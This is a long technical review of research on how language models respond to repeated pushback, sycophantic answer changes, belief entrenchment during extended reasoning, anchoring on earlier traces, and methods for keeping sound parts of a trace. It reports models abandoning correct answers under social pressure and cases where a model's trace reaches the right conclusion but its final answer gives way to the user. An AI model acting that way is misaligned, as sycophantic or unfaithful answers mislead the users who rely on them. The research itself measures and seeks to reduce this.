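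He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, followed accuracy over ten turns. After the first answer, they repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times. They described the results with a two-state Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. If $a_i$ is the accuracy at turn $i$, $p_{TF}$ the chance that a right answer becomes wrong, and $p_{FT}$ the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, then

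$$a_{i+1} = (1-p_{TF})\,a_i + p_{FT}\,(1-a_i), \qquad a_\infty = \frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF}+p_{FT}}$$

Here $a_\infty$ is the long-run accuracy, which depends on the two rates but not on the starting accuracy. If $p_{TF}$ is 10% and $p_{FT}$ is 5%, accuracy moves toward 33%. After one challenge, it would fall from 60% to 56%, or rise from 20% to 22%.

On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1% when researchers repeatedly asked it to think again. Its predicted long-run accuracy, averaged over the three prompts, was about 12 points below its first-turn accuracy. When the researchers repeated the question without any pushback, accuracy changed by no more than 2.8 points, so the pushback probably caused most of the decline.

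In these runs, models could answer only with a letter, but accuracy also fell when a model wrote out its reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoned step by step in a version that combined each challenge with a rewording of the question, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 50.0% when the challenge was "You are wrong".

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by roughly two points from about 10%. This gain does not show that the model was finding its mistakes. He and colleagues point out that random guessing can produce the same pattern, since a model that starts with mostly wrong answers has few right ones to lose and sometimes switches to the right option by chance. Their two-state model also counts a move from one wrong answer to another as no change, so it cannot be used to estimate $s_W$.

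### Nine reasoning models under eight challenges

Reasoning models might resist pressure better because they can work through the problem again. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine of them on 700 multiple-choice questions. When a model's first answer was right, they gave it eight challenges in random order, including simple doubt, a suggested wrong answer, an emotional appeal, an insult, and claims that an expert or most people disagreed.

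Average accuracy across the eight rounds ranged from 86.3% for Claude 4.5 to 98.9% for GPT-5.1. GPT-4o, the older model used for comparison, scored 91.3%. Eight of the nine models scored higher than GPT-4o on a separate measure of consistency. This measure weights the result of each round $i$ by $\gamma^i$, with $\gamma$ below one half, so a failure in one round lowers the score more than failures in all the later rounds together. DeepSeek-R1 therefore beat GPT-4o on consistency despite a lower average accuracy of 89.9%. It was right 98.3% of the time after the first challenge but only 86.3% after the eighth.

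The number of challenges also affects which answers appear firm. The open model gpt-oss-120b kept 95% of its right answers through all eight rounds, while Claude 4.5 kept 48%. When a model abandoned a right answer, it most often stayed wrong for at least two rounds and then returned to the right one. Claude 4.5 did this on 173 questions, and on another 94 it switched between right and wrong at least three times. A filter that stopped after three challenges would reject some right answers that the model would return to by the sixth.

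Li and colleagues challenged only answers that were right at the start, so their study cannot show whether a model is more likely to keep an answer when it is correct. A model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score, even if it held on to its mistakes just as firmly.

They also tested whether the model's confidence, based on the probabilities of its answer tokens, predicted correctness. The AUROC was 0.57, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Confidence averaged 93.5% and varied little. The analysis includes as many answers as GPT-5.1 initially got right, so the AUROC probably measures how well confidence predicts whether that one model will keep a correct answer, rather than whether its first answer is correct. The model changed 9.3% of the answers in the lowest-confidence third and 6.2% of those in the highest-confidence third.

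Confidence-aware response generation, an earlier method for keeping models consistent, adds a confidence score to each previous answer in the conversation. It did not help GPT-5.1, whose average accuracy was 98.5% without the method, 98.3% with scores taken from its answers and 98.9% with random scores. Li and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but accuracy was already so high that the method had little room to improve it. The small advantage of random scores may be noise.

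### What the wording measures

In the FlipFlop experiment, models changed 23.5% of their answers after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57.3% after "I don't think so, are you sure?" The wording of the challenge can therefore have a larger effect than many of the differences between models.

When pushback names another answer, that suggestion also influences the model. Li and colleagues conclude that suggesting a wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model, but their failure counts show a weaker effect. Of the 1,108 failures they classify by kind of challenge, 14% followed such a suggestion, close to the one in eight expected if all eight challenges worked equally well.

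Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared two challenges that were identical except that one named an answer. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points in three small open models. A selection method that challenges each candidate answer by naming its rival would therefore partly measure how suggestible the model is.

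Even the placement of a formatting instruction can affect how often a model gives way under pushback. Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction to reply with a letter out of the challenge and into the original question. On the same 36 questions, one Qwen model then gave way 19 percentage points more often and another 7.8 points less often.

Newer models also respond differently to different kinds of pressure. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed each conversation with and without the challenge to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning.

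On 240 moral questions, users either stated the opposite opinion or only disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 points more often after a moderately confident opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild dispute. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13.1 points and the dispute added 21.7. Neither kind of pressure had much effect on Opus 5. Across ten of the models, the rankings for the two kinds of pressure had almost no correlation (−0.01).

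Huang and Zhang also sampled each model's answer to each moral question 21 times. The challenges had effects about 37 to 40 points larger when the samples disagreed than when they all agreed. If the same holds for problems with a correct answer, pushback would partly duplicate the information from a vote among samples.

A challenge that includes an argument is more than pressure, because the argument could contain useful evidence. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options and used them to challenge right answers. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. Attributing the argument to the challenged model itself raised the abandonment rate by 7.1 points on average. In tests that used one model's arguments to challenge another, the identity of the challenged model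 explained 77% of the variation in the results, and the source of the argument explained 12%.

Nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers fail this test, so failing it is little reason to doubt an answer from that model. Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so their results do not show whether wrong answers would have failed even more often.

### Recalculating and giving way

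The best evidence on whether pushback separates right answers from wrong ones comes from Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems. The models had to track two counters through a series of updates and say whether one of them passed a threshold. Huang and Zhang compared right and wrong answers to problems with the same number of updates and the same threshold, which largely removes the effect of difficulty.

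Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated a moderately confident opposing opinion and by 65 points after a mild dispute. Under the opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 instead gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, so selecting the answers it kept would have favored its mistakes.

The two models also differed in what they wrote before answering again. Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 15% of its replies without a challenge, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Under those four challenges, 85% to 94% of the replies with new calculations ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing work. When it was challenged with the opposing opinion, 98% of its replies without visible calculations switched sides.

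For Sonnet 4.6, the challenge seems to have worked mainly by prompting the model to solve the problem again. Sampling a fresh trace also does this, without showing the model its old answer or a user's objection. To show that pushback adds anything, researchers would need to find that a selection method based on it does better than a vote over new traces that uses the same number of tokens. Huang and Zhang did not make this comparison.

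They did test whether a written derivation protects an answer. They replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with prepared text, then challenged it. When the text contained only the right value and conclusion, pushback raised the rate of answer changes by 17 to 32 points. When it contained the full, correct derivation, pushback raised the rate by only 4 to 6 points.

A derivation with one deliberate error also made the model less likely to abandon its wrong conclusion, though the effect was weaker than for a correct derivation. Sonnet 4.6 faced two challenges that disputed the answer. It corrected the flawed derivation in 57% of its replies to the first and 38% to the second, and abandoned the correct one in 6% and 4%. Surviving the first challenge would therefore multiply the odds that an answer was right by about 2.2, and surviving the second by about 1.5. These figures come from 21 problem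 settings, and the protective effect of a correct derivation on new problems was uncertain.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, but also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. Whether an answer survives pushback may depend on which effect is stronger in a particular conversation, and neither effect is evidence about the problem the model was asked to solve.

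Training can also make a model firmer without improving its judgment. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) challenged right answers with unsupported disagreement and wrong answers with real evidence. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist the unsupported disagreement. On a fact-checking benchmark, the share of right answers it abandoned fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when given evidence also fell, by 49 to 54 points.

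The trade-off appeared in three of the four models. In the fourth, the training did not make the model firmer. Surviving pushback is a better sign of good reasoning if the same model would have changed its answer when given good evidence. A test that uses only pressure cannot show whether it would have.

### When the reasoning holds and the answer changes

A model can also give way in its answer while its trace still supports the original conclusion. Li, Krishnan and Padman studied such cases in a second paper, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026). They recorded separately whether the trace reached the right conclusion and whether the final answer was right:

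| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace right** | Both hold | Unfaithful capitulation |
| **Trace wrong** | The answer is right despite the trace | Both fail |

In one example, the user asked "Are you sure?" after Qwen3-32B answered a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. The model worked through the options again and correctly concluded in its trace that the answer was C, but then answered D.

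The researchers again challenged right answers up to eight times and looked at the first reply in which the answer became wrong. Qwen3-32B can run with or without a separate thinking stage, so they compared the two on the same questions. The counts in the last two columns follow from the published percentages:

| Questions | Thinking | First flips | Trace still right | Trace wrong or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
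| General knowledge | On | 67 | 34 (51%) | 33 |
| General knowledge | Off | 179 | 23 (13%) | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, mostly ten options) | On | 40 | 20 (50%) | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, mostly ten options) | Off | 82 | 12 (15%) | 70 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the separate thinking stage creates the gap between trace and answer. The counts support a more limited claim. With thinking on, there were 19 more cases of unfaithful capitulation across the two sets, but 173 fewer cases in which the trace also failed. Unfaithful capitulation rose as a percentage of flips mainly because thinking prevented most of the other flips.

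There is little evidence from other models. The trace was still right in 12 of 14 first flips by gpt-oss-20b on the general-knowledge questions and in 9 of 17 on MMLU-Pro. For Gemma 4, which the researchers ran without its thinking stage, the figures were 4 of 21 and 2 of 9. On school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-32B's trace was still right in only 8 of 25 cases, perhaps because the answer there is the last step of the calculation.

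A language model had judged what each trace concluded, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to check those judgments in 100 cases of unfaithful capitulation. GPT-4o agreed in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and chose a different answer in one. In 84% of the 80 cases where Li and colleagues examined answer probabilities, the right answer was the most probable immediately after the trace, although the model's full reply had given a wrong one.

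A filter based only on final answers would discard these traces even though their reasoning had survived the challenge. Trying to fix this by rewriting the answer whenever it disagreed with the trace lowered accuracy. On the general-knowledge questions, 13% of the rewrites corrected a mistake and 56% introduced one, and overall accuracy fell by 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, 19% corrected a mistake and 35% introduced one, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

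Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the traces, which contain both the user's suggested answer and the right one, so the rewritten reply may use either. Another likely cause is that a disagreement between the trace and the answer does not show which is right. When the trace is wrong and the answer is right, rewriting the answer to match the trace introduces an error.

### Checking candidates instead of pressuring them

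The simplest way to select answers using pushback is to ask the model to think again and trust an answer more if the model keeps it. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) treats this persistence as a qualitative measure of confidence and finds that the phrasing of the prompt easily affects it. If a prompt makes the model change its answer more often, fewer answers survive, but each surviving answer is more convincing.

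In related methods, a model examines the candidates without pretending to disagree. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), a model writes four solutions and the software groups them by answer. A verifier then reads the problem and one solution for each answer, without seeing the vote counts, and chooses an answer. As the title indicates, the advantage over voting depends on having a stronger verifier.

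Hiding the votes removes one source of pressure. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compared models' responses to groups that unanimously supported a right or a wrong answer. The wrong groups increased harmful answer changes much more than the right groups increased helpful ones. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a request to reflect before revising reliably reduced the harmful changes while preserving the helpful ones.

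Instructions to stand firm have a similar limitation. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested six methods on three datasets and found that as models became more resistant to wrong groups, they also became less open to right ones. Models disagreed with the group when they could check the answer themselves. The paper therefore recommends giving the model a way to check its answer instead of another instruction to resist.

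In *EdgeJury* (2026), several small models criticize one another's candidate answers. A "chairman" model then uses the criticisms to write a final answer, and a verifier checks each factual claim in it against the original candidates. The verifier can catch a claim that the candidates contradict, but it is not allowed to use outside knowledge, so a mistake that all the candidates share would pass.

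## Whether longer reasoning revises a belief or hardens it

What a model writes depends on the text it has already written. If an early step contains a mistake, the model may later correct it or build on it as if it were part of the question. Some researchers see extended reasoning as revision, while others suspect that it often hardens the model's first leaning, an effect called belief entrenchment. Extended reasoning differs from user pushback because all the new text comes from the model.

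Reasoning improves answers on average. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut off traces from five open models at each tenth of their length and forced an answer from each partial trace. Accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks was 18 to 33 percentage points higher with the full trace than with no reasoning. Random tokens or reasoning about another question, cut to the same length, raised accuracy by about 4 points at most, so the models were using the content of the reasoning.

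But on GPQA Diamond, 7% to 11% of answers changed from right to wrong, and confidence grew about as much in wrong answers as in right ones. A model could correct many mistakes and still give too much weight to the answer it first favored.

### The martingale property

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely but expects to think it 80% likely after another hour of thought. The forecaster should say 80% now. A rational reasoner can expect to change its mind, but it cannot predict the direction. From 70%, for example, its belief might be equally likely to rise to 90% or fall to 50%.

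This is the martingale property. If $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the belief before reasoning and $b_{\text{post}}$ the belief afterward, then

$$E[\,b_{\text{post}} \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p\,] = p$$

Zhou and colleagues pointed out that an exact forecast of whether a trace will end correctly automatically has this property. The beliefs a model expresses in its text may not have it.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the property to measure hardening. A single change of belief proves little, because the reasoning may have justified it. They therefore looked at many questions together and tested whether the starting belief on each question, $p_i$, predicted how far the belief then moved, $\Delta_i$. The Martingale Score is the slope of the best-fitting straight line, where a bar marks an average over all the questions:

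$$M = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)}{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}$$

Suppose a model's belief rises from 0.7 to 0.8 on one question and falls from 0.3 to 0.2 on another. The starting beliefs are 0.4 apart and the changes, +0.1 and −0.1, are 0.2 apart, so the score is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. A positive score means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. If the beliefs had moved to 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the score would be −0.5.

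### Scores by question, prompt and method

He et al. used three kinds of yes-or-no question. The first came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, and the second from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite arguments against their opinions. The third asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

The six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are now more than a year old. Each either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It had no special instructions, a prompt to think critically, or a "prior-conforming" prompt to argue only for its existing belief. GPT-4o then read each text and assigned a probability after every step. Averaging the published scores over the six models gives the following:

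| Questions | Method | No prompt | Critical thinking | Prior-conforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Step by step | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Forecasting | Debate | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Opinions | Step by step | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Opinions | Debate | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Paper review | Step by step | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Paper review | Debate | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 individual scores were positive. One step has a small effect. At a score of 0.10, two beliefs that start 40 points apart will be 44 points apart after one step. If the slope stayed the same for five steps, the gap would grow to 64 points.

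The prompts had the expected effect on forecasting with step-by-step reasoning, but not consistently elsewhere. He and colleagues report an overall average score of 0.082 with the prior-conforming prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.072 with the critical prompt. These appear to be averages of absolute values, which count a negative score as hardening. With the signs kept, the averages are 0.064, 0.070 and 0.066, in the same order, so the prior-conforming prompt did not raise the score overall, although it was designed to cause hardening.

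Debate also had mixed effects. He et al. conclude that it reduces entrenchment, and none of its 18 forecasting scores differed clearly from zero. But on paper review, debate scored higher than step-by-step reasoning. The comparison is rough because a turn in a debate and a step in a trace are different units.

Forecasting questions have known outcomes, so He and colleagues could compare the Martingale Score with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. For step-by-step forecasting, the trend line for the Brier score was slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04. A mildly entrenched combination of model and prompt therefore tended to do worse than always saying 50%. He and colleagues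 did not establish the same link for paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard for accuracy.

### What else could produce a positive score

One objection is that the beliefs come from GPT-4o, not from the model that did the reasoning. GPT-4o is instructed to give its own probability as an independent observer, so the score partly measures how much the text persuades GPT-4o. GPT-4o also receives all the steps at once, so later steps could influence its rating of earlier ones.

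He and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of three other models and two people, and found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. This is good evidence that the judges agree on which answers a text supports, but weaker evidence about the small changes from step to step. The judges could also share a tendency to follow one-sided arguments. Random, independent rating errors are less of a concern because they would make the score too low. For example, if GPT-4o rates a belief too high at first and correctly afterward, the belief appears to fall.

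A more basic objection is that the first statement may leave out what the model could work out. Suppose a model says 60% on 100 questions and reasoning raises every one to 90%, while on another 100 it says 40% and reasoning lowers them to 10%. The Martingale Score is 3 (0.6 / 0.2). Whether the reasoning helped depends on the outcomes:

| Events that happen, of those first rated 60% and 40% | Brier score before reasoning | Brier score after reasoning |
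|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 60 and 40 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

In the top row, the model was too cautious at first and the reasoning corrected this. In the bottom row, the first statement was accurate and the reasoning made the model overconfident. The Martingale Score cannot distinguish between these cases.

The results suggest that longer reasoning both revises and hardens beliefs. He and colleagues found that beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth on average, except with the prior-conforming prompt, so some of the predictable movement was probably useful. But the link with worse forecasts suggests that some beliefs also hardened. DeepSeek R1, the only model tested that was trained specifically to reason at length, was the least prone to entrenchment, and its beliefs were more likely to move toward the truth. One model is too few to generalize from, so it remains uncertain how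 much current reasoning models harden their beliefs.

A score of zero also doesn't show that a model revises its beliefs, because a model that never changes any belief scores exactly zero.

### Answers that settle when a model repeats them

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property without a separate judge. In their procedure, prompted predictive resampling, the model answers the same multiple-choice question many times in one continuous text, so that each new answer can depend on all the earlier ones. The researchers read the probabilities of the options directly from the model:

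$$\theta_n(a) = P(A_{n+1} = a \mid A_1, \dots, A_n, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the answers so far. If the property holds, the average of $\theta_n$ over many such sequences stays the same as $n$ grows. With Llama-3.1-8B on a commonsense question, the average drifted for about the first five answers and then leveled off. Kim and colleagues suggest that a few answers give the model little information about its own uncertainty, while a longer list shows whether its answers favor one option or are spread across several.

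They could shorten the drift by seeding. They first asked the question in the ordinary way five times, independently, and put those answers into the prompt before the repeated ones. The averages then stayed nearly level from the start. Seeding also had a large effect on the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | TinyMMLU (general knowledge) | AI2-ARC (science) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
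| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Repeated answers, one seed | 59.2% | 77.8% | 74.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |

Without seeds, the model's answers converged on a pattern much less accurate than its ordinary answers. The prompt may be part of the cause, since its sample output switches between letters and could lead the model to vary its answers. Five seeds restored the original accuracy but barely improved on it.

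The effect on calibration, the match between confidence and the share of correct answers, was mixed. Compared with asking the ordinary question, using five seeds reduced the average mismatch from 0.25 to 0.13 on TinyMMLU but increased it from 0.11 to 0.20 on CommonsenseQA. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a coherent model is not necessarily well calibrated.

Pólya's urn, a standard example from probability theory, shows why. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same color. After the first draw, the share of red balls is equally likely to be two thirds or one third, which averages to one half, the share before the draw. At every later draw, the expected share of red also equals the current share, so the share is a martingale. Yet the share in each urn gradually settles, perhaps near 90% red in one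 and 20% in another, and the first few draws have the most influence on the final value.

A model that adds its own answers to its prompt can harden its beliefs in the same way. Its early answers affect later ones without adding evidence about the question, and the Martingale Score could still be zero. A model can also be coherent but wrong from the start, as with the wrong majorities that resampling cannot fix. For example, if a model always gives Sydney an 80% probability of being Australia's capital, its belief never drifts, even though the capital is Canberra.

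These tests used single letters with no reasoning in between, so they cannot show whether long traces settle in the same way. Tracking the answer distribution over the course of a trace shows how it shifts, but telling whether the reasoning hardened a belief or usefully revised it also requires tests that change the earlier text.

### Continuing from another model's mistake

Ballon and colleagues ran such a test by giving a stronger model the beginning of a weaker model's trace. They used only cases where the weaker model, forced to answer at that point, was wrong. The stronger model either answered at once or continued reasoning first. The ranges below cover the different pairs of models:

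| Benchmark | Share of trace given | Correct, at once | Correct, after reasoning | Same wrong answer, at once | Same wrong answer, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 20% | 21–34% | 43–68% | 28–51% | 15–33% |
| GPQA Diamond | 80% | 16–25% | 26–50% | 50–66% | 30–57% |
| MMLU-Pro | 20% | 14–30% | 46–69% | 28–42% | 14–24% |
| MMLU-Pro | 80% | 9–24% | 21–45% | 57–75% | 40–60% |

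Further reasoning corrected many answers, which is good evidence that a model can revise reasoning it has inherited. But further reasoning became less effective as the inherited text grew longer. When given 80% of the weaker model's trace, the stronger model often repeated the weaker model's answer even when it was allowed to keep reasoning.

Part of this decline comes from the choice of questions. A weaker model that is still wrong after 80% of its trace is probably facing a harder question than one that is wrong after 20%, when it may not have worked anything out yet. The stronger model might also have failed more of the harder questions from scratch, and might have reached the same wrong answer. The rates therefore reflect question difficulty and mistakes the models share, as well as anchoring (the pull of the earlier text).

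### Recovering from a distraction

Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, controlled for difficulty by testing models on questions they could already solve. They cut a model's trace, inserted a passage the same model had written about a different question, and let it continue. On mathematics questions that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average.

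Recovery had little to do with general ability. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

Training seems to matter more. Small models trained on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than those trained on traces from two other models, although their benchmark scores were similar. Further reinforcement learning raised their recovery rates by 15 to 29 points. Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning helps because it exposes models to failed attempts and rewards them for recovering.

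The distraction did the most damage when it came at the beginning, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the model's first paragraph, the recovery rate rose above 83.5% for all but two models. The opening words of a trace help the model return to the problem, even though they may poorly predict whether the trace will succeed.

An irrelevant passage should be easier for a model to reject than a plausible error. When Liao and colleagues planted errors, for example, the accuracy of smaller models fell sharply.

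Li and Goyal also tried the opposite test, giving models the start of a stronger model's reasoning on problems they could almost never solve. No model solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems in the set common to all the models tested. Some rejected reasoning that already contained the correct answer. Models therefore accept some reasoning more readily than other reasoning, and starting from better reasoning does not guarantee a better answer.

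### Keeping the sound part of a trace

If a trace goes wrong only partway through, software could keep the sound beginning and have a model rewrite the rest. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, developed a method for this called CROP. A verifier, such as a process reward model, gives each step $t$ a risk score $R_t$. CROP keeps all the steps before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, so the length of the retained prefix is

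$$M_\lambda = \max\{m : R_t \le \lambda \text{ for every } t \le m\}$$

To set the threshold, CROP uses $n$ finished traces with labeled errors. It chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of retained prefixes that contain an error}}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 299 labeled traces and a limit $\alpha$ of 5%, at most 14 of the retained prefixes may contain an error. If new traces come from the same source as the labeled ones, the probability that a retained prefix contains a labeled error is at most 5%. This conformal guarantee holds even with a poor verifier, although CROP may then keep very little of each trace.

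The guarantee holds on average over all traces. On the most complex arithmetic problems in the test, 7.3% of the prefixes contained an error. When Cheung and colleagues set the threshold on arithmetic and applied it to GSM8K's word problems, 14.8% contained an error. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the model writes after the prefix.

Four small models then solved the problems again from the question alone, the full trace or the retained prefix. CROP did better than the best alternative in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Among traces that contained a labeled error and ended in a wrong answer, the result depended on where the prefix stopped:

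| Where the prefix stopped | Accuracy compared with question alone | Accuracy compared with full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last sound step | +5.7 points | +21.9 points |
| Just before the first error | +5.9 points | +20.3 points |
| After the first error | −20.1 points | −1.4 points |

Continuing from a sound beginning therefore scored about six points higher than starting fresh, while continuing from a beginning that included the error scored 20 points lower.

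### When starting afresh is better

The clearest evidence of anchoring comes from Llama-3.1-8B, because another Llama model had written the original traces. Cheung and colleagues counted how often it repeated or corrected a wrong answer, and how often it spoiled a right one:

| Problems | Text given to the model | Repeats wrong answer | Corrects wrong answer | Spoils right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
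| Arithmetic | Question alone | 12.8% | 47.4% | 24.1% |
| Arithmetic | Full trace | 74.3% | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| Arithmetic | CROP prefix | 31.8% | 23.5% | 5.1% |
| GSM8K | Question alone | 8.1% | 47.8% | 21.5% |
| GSM8K | Full trace | 31.1% | 42.7% | 17.0% |
| GSM8K | CROP prefix | 11.6% | 53.1% | 19.5% |

Without seeing the trace, the model repeated 12.8% of the wrong arithmetic answers, which reflects mistakes that the two models tend to share. Showing it the full trace raised that rate by more than 60 percentage points.

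Removing an error did not always stop the model from repeating it. In one problem, Smendrick has 141 cards and Becca has 12 more, so Becca has 153. The original trace contained the wrong sum, 147. CROP removed that step and kept the 14 correct ones before it, but the model made the same mistake, although it answered 153 when given only the question.

A fresh start corrected far more wrong arithmetic answers than the full trace did, but it also spoiled more right ones. Let $w$ be the probability that the existing answer is wrong, $r$ the rate at which a method corrects wrong answers, and $d$ the rate at which it spoils right ones. A fresh start is better than continuing from the trace when

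$$w\,(r_{\text{fresh}} - r_{\text{trace}}) > (1-w)\,(d_{\text{fresh}} - d_{\text{trace}})$$

With the rates in the table, $w$ must be above about 32% for arithmetic and 47% for GSM8K. The published accuracies imply that only about 8% and 24% of the original answers were wrong, so the full trace was more accurate overall, by 13.6 points on arithmetic and 2.2 on GSM8K.

These thresholds are probably too high for ordinary use. The prompts limited the models to three or four short lines of reasoning, and some of the published attempts that started from the question alone ran out of tokens. A fresh attempt with enough room to finish would probably replace fewer right answers with wrong ones.

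A practical policy is to continue when a reliable check supports the steps so far, and to start again when the answer is doubtful and nobody can locate the error. Disagreement among independent samples is one sign that an answer is doubtful. The old attempt can still count in a vote alongside the new one, which reduces the risk of losing a right answer.

Starting over removes the influence of the earlier text but not the model's tendency to misread the question. In tests of PIVOT, rewriting an unstable problem worked far better than retrying the original wording. So a fresh start may also need new wording or a different model.
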